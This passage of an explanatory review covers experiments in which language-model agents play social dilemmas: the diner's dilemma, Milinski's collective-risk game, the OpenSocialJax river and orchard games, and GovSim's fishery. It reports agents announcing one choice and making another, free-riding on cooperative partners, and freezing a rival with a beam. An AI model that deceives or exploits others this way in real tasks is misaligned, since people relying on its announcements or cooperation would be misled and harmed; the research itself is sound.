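| One Llama announcing last, four GPT | 0.23 | 2.68 | 58% | 9% |
| One Llama announcing first, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% | 0% |
| One Llama announcing last, four Claude | −0.10 | 2.67 | 56% | 0% |
| Two Llama, three Claude | 0.64 | 3.34 | 58% | 4% |
| Two Llama, three GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 | 33% | 90% |

In the first five groups, Llama was clearly exploited. It would have earned at least $2 per round by always ordering the expensive option. The gap lasted through all ten rounds. A single GPT or Claude agent among four Llama agents earned between $4.15 and $6.31 per round.

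Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, so it orders the cheap option when the others announce that they will. GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive option whatever Llama announces. Announcing last would then hurt Llama, because it hears more promises that it wrongly believes.

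Their own figures fit this account poorly. GPT majorities announced something other than what they ordered 79% of the time when Llama went first, which means they mostly promised to order cheap. Claude majorities did so 14% of the time, so they mostly announced that they would order expensive. If Llama believed announcements, it should have ordered cheap more often with GPT than with Claude, but it did so less often (31% of the time compared with 52%).

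Llama also rated its trust in the GPT agents at only 1.2 on average in the first five rounds, where 1 means that a partner will definitely defect or lie. In its own groups, Llama kept ordering cheap dishes even though its partners announced expensive ones. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order cheap dishes whatever its partners announce, but does so less often when they order expensive ones. It would then be exploited because it reciprocates too weakly. An agent that reciprocates fully would have switched to expensive dishes after the first round.

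Neither explanation accounts for the last row of the table, where two Llama agents exploited three GPT agents. The payoffs imply that GPT ordered cheap about 90% of the time. It did so about 66% of the time when a single GPT agent announced first among four Llama agents, and rarely or never in all its other groups. A labelling mistake is possible. In another game, when the number of GPT agents among Llama agents rose from one to two, Llama's rate of broken announcements fell from 98% to 43% and GPT's rose from 44% to 93%, so the two models almost swapped rates.

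When GPT and Claude played together, both free-rode, so neither exploited the other. In the first round, both usually announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth, they truthfully announced expensive dishes, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0.

### Why the exploitation depends on the game

Shi and colleagues tested six games and limit their claim to those where one agent's cooperation directly benefits partners that don't cooperate. In the diner's dilemma, for example, each cheap order saves every other diner $1.20. In weakest link, by contrast, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that believes a false promise of high effort wastes its own effort without benefiting the others.

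They also list the El Farol game among those with small gaps, below 0.40. In that game, agents choose whether to go to a bar that is only enjoyable if fewer than half of them go. But their results table shows gaps of up to 8.51, for a single Claude agent among four Llama agents. Those Llama agents stayed at home and got $0, which they would also have got if Claude had stayed at home, so the gap isn't exploitation in the sense of some agents bearing a cost from which others profit.

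The gaps in the public goods game were at most 0.45 tokens, even though its structure should make a cooperative agent just as easy to exploit as in the diner's dilemma. Each contributed token gives every other agent 0.3 tokens whether or not they contribute. The gaps were probably small because agents contributed little. Judging from the average payoffs in same-model groups, GPT contributed about 0.3 of its 5 tokens, Llama 0.8 and Claude 1.2.

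Those contributions are much lower than in the Hierarchical Game, where Claude gave all 20 of its tokens once it could send public messages. Both prompts told agents to maximise their own outcome, and the marginal returns were nearly the same (0.30 and 0.32). But the models were different, and Shi and colleagues had their agents privately plan an action and an announcement separately, which may have suggested to the agents that the two could differ.

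## A shared target with one weak contributor: the collective-risk experiment of October 2026

In a game with a target, unlike the diner's dilemma, contributions help nobody unless the group gives enough in total. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed the best-known version in 2008 with climate change in mind. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six people received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

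About half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, point out that most groups narrowly missed the target. These groups contributed almost the full amount and still faced the lottery.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, by several of the researchers who had tested language models with three multipliers, tested five newer models in Milinski's game: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These are models a company might run in large numbers, not each developer's strongest, and Qwen and Grok ran without a reasoning mode. Each agent had 40 units. It saw what every player had given in every earlier round, but it had to add up the total itself and couldn't send messages.

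### Why the best total is either zero or 120

Let *x* be what an agent gives over the whole game and *p* the probability of catastrophe after a missed target. The agent's expected payoff is

- 40 − *x* if the group gives at least 120
- (1 − *p*) × (40 − *x*) if it gives less

If every agent gives the fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each agent's expected payoff is 40 × (1 − *p*), which is also 20 when *p* = 1/2. The group does best by giving nothing when *p* is below 1/2 and by giving exactly 120 when *p* is above 1/2.

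Two kinds of equilibrium are possible when *p* is below 1. In the first, nobody contributes. This holds at every such risk because a single agent can give at most 40 units and can't reach the target alone. In the second, the group gives exactly 120, since if it gave more, some agent could have saved 2 units without endangering the target. An agent in such a group could instead give nothing and expect to keep 40 × (1 − *p*) units, so the group is in equilibrium only if every agent gives 40*p* or less. At *p* = 1/2 that limit is 20, and all six must give the fair share. At lower risks, six agents within the limit can't reach 120.

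At higher risks the split can be very unequal. When *p* is 0.9, the limit is 36. Three agents could give 36 each and a fourth 12, while the other two give nothing. The three largest contributors would end with 4 units each and the two free-riders with 40 each, yet no agent could gain by changing its own contribution.

As in the public goods game, an agent that gives less than another member of its group earns more. If the group succeeds, the difference in their payoffs equals the difference in their contributions. If it fails, the expected difference in payoffs is 1 − *p* times the difference in contributions, because both agents face the same lottery. At *p* = 1, every member of a failed group ends with nothing.

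Agents can't always divide the cost equally in games with a target. In the version that Willis and colleagues used, each agent either cooperates or defects, and the group does best when exactly the required number cooperate. Unless that number is the whole group, somebody has to free-ride in each round, and agents can share the cost only by taking turns. In Milinski's game, agents can split the cost equally in every round by giving 2 each.

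### Nearly the same contribution at every risk

The researchers first tested same-model groups, with ten games per model at each of eleven risk levels from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Average given at zero risk | Average given at positive risks | Groups reaching 120 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6–21.6 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
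| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.7–20.1 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.0–18.9 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 28.6–39.9 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible payoff averages 25.5 units across the eleven risk levels. Every model except Grok gave roughly the fair share at every positive risk. Gemini came closest, with nearly all its agents giving 2 units in every round. That is ideal when the risk is above 50%, but at 10% each agent kept 20 units when it could have expected 36 by giving nothing.

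Strong risk aversion could explain this. An agent might prefer 20 units for certain to a 90% chance of 40, although the gamble is worth 36 on average. But risk aversion can't explain why Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok also contributed at zero risk, where the choice was between keeping 20 units and keeping 40. Neither can concern for the group, because nobody benefits from those contributions. GPT, which gave nothing at zero risk, distinguished no risk from some risk but not a low risk from a high one.

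Qwen's groups failed in the last round. In the first nine rounds, Qwen agents gave 2 in 99% of their decisions, which usually brought the pool to 108. Then 95% of them gave nothing. If each agent had given the same amount as in the ninth round, every group would have reached the target.

Unlike in the public goods game, skipping a known last round usually isn't the selfish best response here. An agent that has given 18 units and expects the other five to give 2 more each will end with 20 if it does the same. If it skips, the group misses the target and the agent can expect 22 × (1 − *p*). Giving is therefore better at any risk above 1/11. This includes a 10% risk, even though the group would then have done better by never contributing. Skipping makes sense if the agent expects another agent to skip too, as it could correctly have expected among copies of Qwen. At a 90% risk, six agents that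 gave 18 each and then skipped could expect only 2.2 units each, compared with 4 if none had ever contributed.

Grok had the opposite problem. Its groups reached 120 in about the seventh round, and each agent then gave another 13 units on average.

Two phrases in the prompt hinted at an equal split, including "an average of 2 per player per round". Deleting them didn't significantly reduce any model's average contribution. Qwen's average rose to almost 35, so its groups succeeded in all 30 games without the hints. But its expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 because it contributed more than necessary.

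### What stating the goal changed

The basic prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. It never told an agent what to aim for, whereas Tewolde, Seyedin, Shi and their colleagues had told theirs to maximise their own earnings. The researchers therefore ran a version with neutral wording, and another that added "The only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table gives average contributions in same-model groups:

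| Model | Neutral wording, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording made little difference to contributions at zero risk. Stating the goal almost eliminated Claude's and Gemini's pointless contributions and cut Qwen's by about three quarters. So some of the models' apparent inability to respond to the payoffs came from a prompt that didn't specify a goal.

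Only GPT moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to the fair share at 90%. Its groups never reached the target at 10%, so each agent could expect about 29 units, more than the 20 left after giving the fair share but less than the 36 expected from giving nothing. The researchers tried only one sentence about the goal and didn't test a goal of helping the group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from having any goal and how much from having a selfish one.

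The models could often identify the better option without acting on it. In separate calls, the researchers asked one agent per group whether it would earn more on average by giving the fair share and succeeding or by giving nothing and failing. Claude answered all 90 questions correctly, Gemini 89 and GPT 76. Yet the questioned agents from these three models gave nearly the same amount at a 10% risk (20.1 units) as at a 90% risk (20.3). Qwen always answered that giving nothing was better, but gave 18 units.

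This comparison has two weaknesses. The question described two outcomes for the whole group, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model knew its best response to its partners. The models also had to output only their decision when making a move, but when answering the question they only had to write nothing after their answer, so they may have calculated more before answering than before moving.

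### Scripted partners

The researchers put one model in a group with five scripted partners to separate its behaviour from that of its copies. The partners always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's previous average. The model saw their moves but didn't know that the partners were programs.

The model's best response is to give nothing if its partners always give nothing, because it can't reach the target alone, or if they always give 4, because they reach it without the model. If they always give 2, they contribute 100 in total, and the model's best response is to give nothing if the risk is below 50% and 20 in total if it is above 50%.

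The models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games, each time by giving exactly 20. Giving 20 was a best response in 300 of the games, and the models never played optimally in the other 700. Gemini played optimally in all 60 of its games where 20 was a best response, GPT in 55, Claude in 35, Grok in 30 and Qwen in 6.

But 186 out of 1,000 understates how well the models played. To play optimally with partners that always give 0 or 4, a model would have to give nothing in the first round, before it has seen them move. A fairer test is how much it gives once the outcome can no longer change, which usually happened after the sixth round with these partners.

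| Model | Total given, partners give 0 | Total given, partners give 2 | Total given, partners give 4 | Given too late to matter, partners give 0 | Given too late to matter, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
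| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly stopped contributing in time. They gave the most when partners gave a moderate amount and less when partners gave nothing or everything. Huberman and Glance's opportunists behave similarly, but here the payoffs justify it, since an agent's contribution matters only when the group is near the target. A conditional cooperator that matched its partners would give the most when they gave everything, which is when its contribution was least useful.

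Qwen contributed far more when its partners gave nothing than when they gave their fair share. The pool never reached the target, so those partners gained nothing and this wasn't exploitation in the usual sense. Grok's contribution depended mainly on its first move, which was 4 in about half its games and 2 in the rest.

With the three partners that contributed fixed amounts, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its combined effect with partner type, explained at most 5%, compared with 50% for an agent that always played the best response. The phrase "without adaptation" in the paper's title therefore describes the models' response to risk better than their response to partners.

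The partners that copied the group's average were meant to respond to the model, but four of them giving 2 would keep giving 2 whether the model gave 0 or 4. The average is 1.6 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, and the nearest allowed contribution to both is 2. These tests therefore can't show how a model treats a partner that would reward or punish it.

### One skipped round in a mixed group

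The researchers then tested groups of six that mixed two models, covering every pair of models and every possible split of the seats. All-Gemini groups had reached the target in every game, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30.

Suppose the five Gemini agents give 20 each and Qwen gives 2 in the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. The pool ends at 118. With a 90% risk, the expected payoffs are:

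| | Units kept before the lottery | Expected payoff | Payoff if Qwen had given 2 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 2.2 | 20 |
| Each Gemini agent | 20 | 2.0 | 20 |

By skipping one contribution, Qwen ends up 0.2 units ahead of its partners but 17.8 units worse off than if it had contributed. Qwen did contribute in the last round of some of the actual games, so the averages at this risk were higher, at 9.5 for Qwen and 9.2 for each Gemini agent.

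One partner could have prevented the failure by giving 4 instead of 2 in one round. It would have kept 18 units, far more than its expected payoff after a failure. But Gemini had no reason to expect a shortfall, since Qwen had given its fair share for nine rounds, and after the tenth round it was too late to respond. The agents also had no memory of earlier games. Gemini's failure to make up the difference therefore isn't good evidence that it can't adapt.

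Groups whose other members regularly gave more than their share could still reach the target with one weak contributor. Five Claude agents giving 21 units each contribute 105, so 18 from Qwen are enough. These groups succeeded in all 30 games, as did groups of five Grok agents and one Qwen agent. GPT agents did not give enough extra to make up for a weak contributor, and their success rate fell from 78% in all-GPT groups to 30% in groups with one Qwen agent.

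Across all pairs, 323 groups containing Qwen missed the target. The researchers calculated that 298 of them would have reached it if every Qwen agent that skipped the last round had given 2 instead. The calculation holds all other moves fixed and often changes the moves of several Qwen agents at once, so it doesn't show that persuading one of them would have been enough.

How much Qwen contributes depends heavily on the prompt. In same-model groups, the share of its agents that skipped the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across wordings. The mixed groups used only the basic prompt. Without the two hints, Qwen overpaid so much that it might have rescued other models instead. Each combination of pairing, seat split and risk level also had only ten games, and the models sat in the same positions in all ten, so an effect of position could be mistaken for an effect of the mix.

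### Partners that give too much

Grok could make up the shortfall in groups that would otherwise have missed the target because of Qwen. If five Qwen agents give 18 units each, the sixth agent must give 30 for the group to reach the target. Groups of five Qwen agents and one Grok agent succeeded in 25 of 30 games, compared with 7 when the sixth agent was Claude and none when it was Gemini. At a 50% risk, Grok's expected payoff was 13.4 units, while each Qwen agent's was 19.7. Grok was exploited, but it still did better than in all-Grok groups, where its expected payoff was 5.9.

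Most of the other models gave less when they had more Grok partners. The last column shows how much of their shortfall below 2 units per round came after the group had reached the target, across all groups with Grok.

| Model | Given with one Grok partner | Given with five Grok partners | Shortfall after reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 16.1 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.5 | 14.6 | 88% |
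| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.7 | 10.5 | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.1 | 20.8 | 72% |

The researchers' description of this as free-riding on generous partners fits GPT much better than Claude or Gemini. GPT held back while the group still needed money, whereas Claude and Gemini mainly stopped contributing once further contributions were useless. With five Grok partners and a 90% risk, GPT's expected payoff was 30.6 units, compared with 5.8 for each partner.

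When agents hold back like this, a generous partner may not make the group any safer. Groups of five GPT agents and one Grok agent succeeded in 77% of games, almost the same rate as groups of six GPT agents. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign Grok's contributions, so it isn't certain that GPT gave less because Grok gave more.

In *The art of compensation* (2024), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues had predicted such behaviour. In their model, groups of six play a single round, and at least three members must cooperate to avoid the risk of losing everything. Some members are artificial agents with a fixed chance of cooperating, and the others adapt by copying higher earners in their population. When the risk was high and the artificial agents rarely cooperated, the adaptive members cooperated more to compensate. When the artificial agents were reliable enough to meet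 the threshold, the adaptive members mostly stopped cooperating.

This compensation can go too far. With three adaptive players and three artificial agents, success dipped when the artificial agents cooperated often but not reliably, because the adaptive players had already cut back. When only two of the six were adaptive, they couldn't meet the threshold alone and never cooperated. This last result is partly due to a simplification in the equations, which assume that a group's artificial agents either all cooperate or all refuse, so two adaptive players never face a case where the agents fall just short and need their help.

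Generous agents can also encourage cooperation by making a difficult target easier to reach. In the 2022 preprint of *The art of compensation*, adding cooperative artificial agents raised cooperation among the adaptive players when five of the six members had to cooperate. Adding the agents to a team too small to reach the target always raised its success, but substituting them for members of a team that could already reach it lowered its success when the risk was high.

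There is some evidence that people compensate too. Terrucha and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups of three people and three artificial agents succeeded no more often than groups of six people, but the people in the mixed groups earned more on average.

GPT's behaviour with Grok fits this theory, but the theory also predicts a strong response to risk, which the models mostly lacked. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) describes agents that pay to learn the risk and cooperate only when it is above a personal limit. The language models got this information for free and always repeated it correctly when asked, but only GPT with a stated goal behaved roughly like such an agent. The adaptation also differs, because Terrucha's players learn over many games which behaviour earns more, while the language models could only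 react to what they saw within one game.

### Why population size changes which model spreads

To find out which model would spread if users switched to higher earners, the researchers ran a calculation using the payoffs from the same-model and mixed groups. In each step, one agent compares its average payoff with that of another, randomly chosen agent, and copies that agent's model with probability

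1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is how much more the other agent earns. Every so often, an agent running on a new model joins the population and either dies out or takes over. The calculation gives the share of time that each model fills the population in the long run.

In a population of six, all agents play in the same group, so a model that contributes less than the others always earns more than they do. Qwen did best, filling the population 89% of the time at a 10% risk, 66% at 50% and 47% at 90%. At the 90% risk, the expected rate of reaching the target was also 47%, compared with 76% if one of the five models were chosen at random. Both rates average the models' success rates in same-model groups, but the first weights each model by how often it filled the population.

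In a population of 30, agents play in randomly drawn groups of six, and Gemini filled the population almost all the time at 50% and 90% risk. To see why, take one Qwen agent in a population of Gemini agents at a 90% risk:

| Population | Qwen's expected payoff | Average Gemini payoff | Chance that Gemini copies Qwen when they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 59% |
| 30 | 9.5 | 18.1 | about 1 in 5,500 |

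The last two columns for 30 agents follow from the researchers' payoffs. Qwen harms its own group equally in both populations, but most Gemini agents in the larger population are in groups without Qwen and earn 20. One extra agent is enough to reverse the order, because in a population of seven each Gemini agent avoids Qwen one time in six, which raises its average to about 11.

In the reverse case, one Gemini agent among 29 Qwen agents earns an expected 2.0 units, while each Qwen agent earns about 2.2. This disadvantage is small enough for Gemini to spread by chance, and once Gemini agents are common enough to form groups of their own, they earn far more.

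At a 10% risk, Qwen did best in both populations, because a Qwen agent can keep its small lead over its partners and loses little on average if the group misses the target. Both models still did poorly. Same-model groups of either had an expected payoff of about 20 units per agent, and could have had 36 by giving nothing.

The winners stayed the same when the researchers made agents more sensitive to payoff differences or enlarged the population to 60 or 120. They were less stable when agents were only a tenth as sensitive. GPT came first in the population of six at 50% and 90% risk, and no model filled that population more than 34% of the time. Removing one of the five models could also change the winner. Agents in populations of 30 or more still played in groups of six, so Gemini's success doesn't contradict Willis and colleagues' finding that selfish strategies spread when groups get larger.

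## A river to clean and an orchard to share: five language models in one group

The agents in the collective-risk experiment knew what a contribution was and how much the group needed. In *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026), agents have to work out how to contribute before they can decide whether to. They play adapted versions of two video games built for reinforcement learners. OpenCleanup is based on Clean Up, in which agents clean a river so that apples can grow. OpenHarvest is based on Commons Harvest, in which agents cooperate by leaving apples on the trees.

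### Hidden rules and private notes

In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents have to lighten dark waste to medium, and medium to light, before they can clear it. They make each tool by picking up two basic tools in order, from four kinds, which gives 16 possible pairs. One pair lightens dark waste, one lightens medium waste, five each clear light waste of one colour, and nine do nothing. The agents have to find out what each pair does by firing at the waste.

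In OpenHarvest, the points for an apple depend on its colour and ripeness. In one game, a cyan apple was worth 1 point unripe, 0.25 ripe and 0.5 over-ripe. Agents learn these values only by eating apples, but the prompt explains the dilemma. An eaten apple usually grows back within the trial if several others hang close by, rarely if there is only one, and never if there are none. Agents that strip a patch have therefore been told that it will stay bare for the rest of the trial.

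Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps. The map and hidden rules stay the same, while the waste and apples reset after each trial. Agents see only their surroundings, can't send messages and never learn each other's scores. Their prompt includes the rule that only the apples they eat themselves count. Each agent keeps private notes and, after every trial, condenses them into a short list of lessons for the next one. The software also records what each agent has discovered about tools and payoffs.

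The researchers tested eight models in groups of five copies, on three maps per game. Three were closed (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna) and five were open (Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B).

### How free-riding grew over the trials

To measure how widely a group shares the cleaning, the researchers calculate the effective number of cleaners:

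1 / (sum of the agents' squared shares of the cleared tiles)

If five agents clear 20% each, the squared shares add up to 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If one agent clears 60% and the others 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.4 and the effective number is 2.5. If one agent does all the clearing, the effective number is 1.

The number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was slow to learn the tools. Agents' notes suggest why. In one GPT-6-Luna group, an agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without going near the river, and concluded that putting the orchard first had worked. Another member cleared 49 tiles in that trial and ate nothing. A GPT-6-Sol agent ate 44 apples without clearing any waste, up from 12 apples in the first trial.

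The researchers suggest that agents see only their own apples, so they credit their reward to harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made the harvest possible. But some agents clearly knew that the apples depended on cleaning. One wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". This was true in the trial it had just played, and the plan fails only if the others reach the same conclusion. Because each agent plans a trial using lessons from the previous one, several can stop cleaning at once, much as Huberman and Glance's opportunists do when their information is old.

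Something similar happened to a GPT-6-Sol agent that had let others clean the river for two trials. By step 116 of the third trial, there were no apples in sight and all four of its partners were in the orchard too, so it set off to check the river.

### Free-riding or division of labour

The number of cleaners can fall because agents are free-riding, or because some are specialising in cleaning while others harvest, which can work well for the group. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers also looked at how much the whole group cleaned. Total cleaning should hold up if agents are specialising, but free-riding should reduce both cleaning and the harvest.

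| Model | Total cleaning, trials 2 to 5 | Apples eaten, trials 2 to 5 | Group's first apple (average step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Slightly down | Held up or rose | 47 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Steady | Held up or rose | 75 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Slightly down | Down | 153 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Down | Down | 74 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Down | Down | 94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Down | Down | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Down | Down | 188 |

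By this test, Claude and Gemma divided the labour, while the two GPT models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek increasingly free-rode. GLM fits neither description well. Claude's agents also started early, clearing or lightening an average of 37 tiles in the first 50 steps of a trial, compared with at most 21 for any other model.

The effective number of cleaners is a flawed measure for the mixed group because it counts tiles that an agent clears but not tiles that it lightens, although someone must lighten a dark tile before anyone can clear it. In the second trial of the GPT-6-Sol game above, the agent saw one partner clear 12 tiles, another lighten 11 and a third lighten 4. The measure gives one effective cleaner for these partners, but would give 2.6 if it also counted lightened tiles. Total cleaning is less affected, because a group that stops lightening waste soon runs out of tiles to clear.

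### Orchards that ran out in every group

In OpenHarvest, no group kept its orchard alive for a full trial. The all-Claude groups lasted longest and earned the most:

| Model | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Apples per agent | Points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
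| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 13.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 13.6 | 8.3 |

Dividing points by points per apple gives an estimate of how many apples each agent ate. Claude's agents ate about 17% more apples than the average of the other models, but earned about 29% more points per apple. This suggests that Claude's lead comes less from keeping the orchard alive than it might seem.

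Most models knew roughly as many of the payoffs as Claude did, so ignorance doesn't explain why they ate so many apples too early. Impatience may be part of the dilemma, since an agent that waits for an apple to reach its best stage risks losing it to another agent.

Claude's restraint didn't last even when all the agents in the group were Claude. After the first trial, one agent resolved never to take the last three apples of a patch, and the orchards survived longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that saving apples was rarely worthwhile because others ate them first, and the orchards ran out sooner. As in Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, cooperation declined even though the group had no dedicated free-rider.

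### Claude among four other models

The researchers then put Claude Opus 5.5 in a mixed group with Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6-Sol, using the same maps and prompts. They plotted the group's returns without listing the numbers, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are clear.

In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning, and its share of the cleared tiles grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The others exploited Claude's cleaning. Claude ate far fewer apples than in the all-Claude groups, and the models that cleaned least gained the most compared with their own same-model groups. The river stayed productive, though, and the mixed group collected more apples than any same-model group except Claude's.

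*OpenSocialJax* concludes that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good. Claude's notes from one of the three games suggest that it had more help than this implies. After the third trial, it wrote that one partner was lightening dark waste, two were lightening medium waste and only one never cleaned. Claude chose to clear the light tiles that the others left. The measure counts only that work, so Claude's share of the cleared tiles probably overstates its share of the labour.

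Claude also might not have gained by stopping cleaning. The researchers compare its harvest with what it ate among its own copies, not with what it would have eaten in the mixed group if it had stopped. In their separate test with GPT-6-Luna, a lone cleaner earned more than an agent in a group where nobody cleaned. If the same was true in the mixed group, continuing to clean may have been Claude's best response, even if the result was unfair.

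In OpenHarvest, Claude lost all of its advantage, and its score fell to the level of the other models. Some of those models did slightly better than in their own groups, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did in theirs. Claude still picked apples at their best stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. It wrote in one note that "apples held back mostly go to others". Agents can fire a beam that sends another agent back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. In one game, Claude used it on the agent that was stripping the most patches, and noted that one or two hits made no difference.

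The same model behaved in opposite ways in the two games. At the river it compensated for some of its partners, doing more of the clearing as they did less. In the orchard it acted as a conditional cooperator and gave up restraint when its partners showed none.

### Why one agent can save the river but not the orchard

Waste builds up in the river at the same rate no matter how many apples the agents eat or how many of them free-ride. Keeping the river clean therefore takes a set amount of work, whoever does it, and one agent can do several agents' share. For example, if waste built up at 10 tiles per 100 steps, an agent that could clean 15 tiles in that time could keep up alone.

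An agent's skill affects how much it can clean. Across the models, agents that knew two or three tools cleaned about 15.6 tiles per 100 steps spent crafting and cleaning, compared with 9.3 for those that knew only one.

An agent that cooperates by holding back can't do several agents' share. Even if it eats nothing, it saves only the apples it would have eaten itself, and its partners can still take those. If five agents each eat one apple per step, they strip a patch of 20 apples in four steps. If one of them eats nothing, the other four still strip it in five. Schelling's whalers face the same limit, unlike his lighthouse builders.

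If this explanation is right, two or three restrained agents might save an orchard where one can't. The researchers tested only one mixed line-up, though, with a single Claude agent, and ran just three games of each kind. Claude was also the strongest player in both environments, so its success at the river may be due as much to ability as to willingness to clean. A less capable agent might have cleaned just as consistently and failed. The models also didn't all run under the same conditions, since DeepSeek, which almost stopped cleaning, played without its reasoning mode.

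### GovSim and the greedy newcomer

The limits of restraint are easier to calculate in GovSim, an older test. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five language-model agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had caught and then talked. The remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapsed if less than 5 tons was left.

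The group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, without shrinking the stock. If one agent takes 20, the other four can make up for it by taking 7.5 each. But if four agents take 20 each, they exceed the limit by 30 tons, and the fifth can't make up for it even by catching nothing.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this lake and on two mathematically identical games about a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs. When the researchers prevented the stronger models from talking, the share of catches above the sustainable limit rose by about 21 percentage points. But the groups lasted only about a month less on average, and that difference could be due to chance.

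They also tested what happens when a greedy agent joins an established group. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months before a newcomer arrived, with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. Overall, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, but the effect differed sharply between games:

| Game | Runs surviving 12 months, no newcomer | Runs surviving 12 months, with newcomer |
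|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 100% | 100% |
| Pasture | 20% | 0% |
| Pollution | 40% | 0% |

The fishery may have survived because GPT-4o had fished cautiously. Without a newcomer, its groups caught only 59% of what the lake could sustain, which left a large surplus for one greedy agent to take. In the other two games, the groups were already close to failure. Piatti and colleagues also told the original four agents to care about their village, so the newcomer wasn't the only change. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

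### How many overfishers a lake can carry

The greedy newcomer ran on the same model as its partners, but *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) mixed different models in the fishery. In same-model groups, DeepSeek-V3 agents caught about 10 tons each per month and lasted all year, while GPT-4o mini agents caught 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. The middle column shows how much the lake would have held at the start of the second month if the agents began the same way in mixed groups.

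| Group | Tons of fish in month 2 (calculated) | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five DeepSeek | 100 | 12 |
| Four DeepSeek, one GPT-4o mini | 80 | 12 |
| Three DeepSeek, two GPT-4o mini | 60 | 6.3 |
| Two DeepSeek, three GPT-4o mini | 40 | 1.0 |
| One DeepSeek, four GPT-4o mini | 20 | 1.3 |
| Five GPT-4o mini | 0 | 1.0 |

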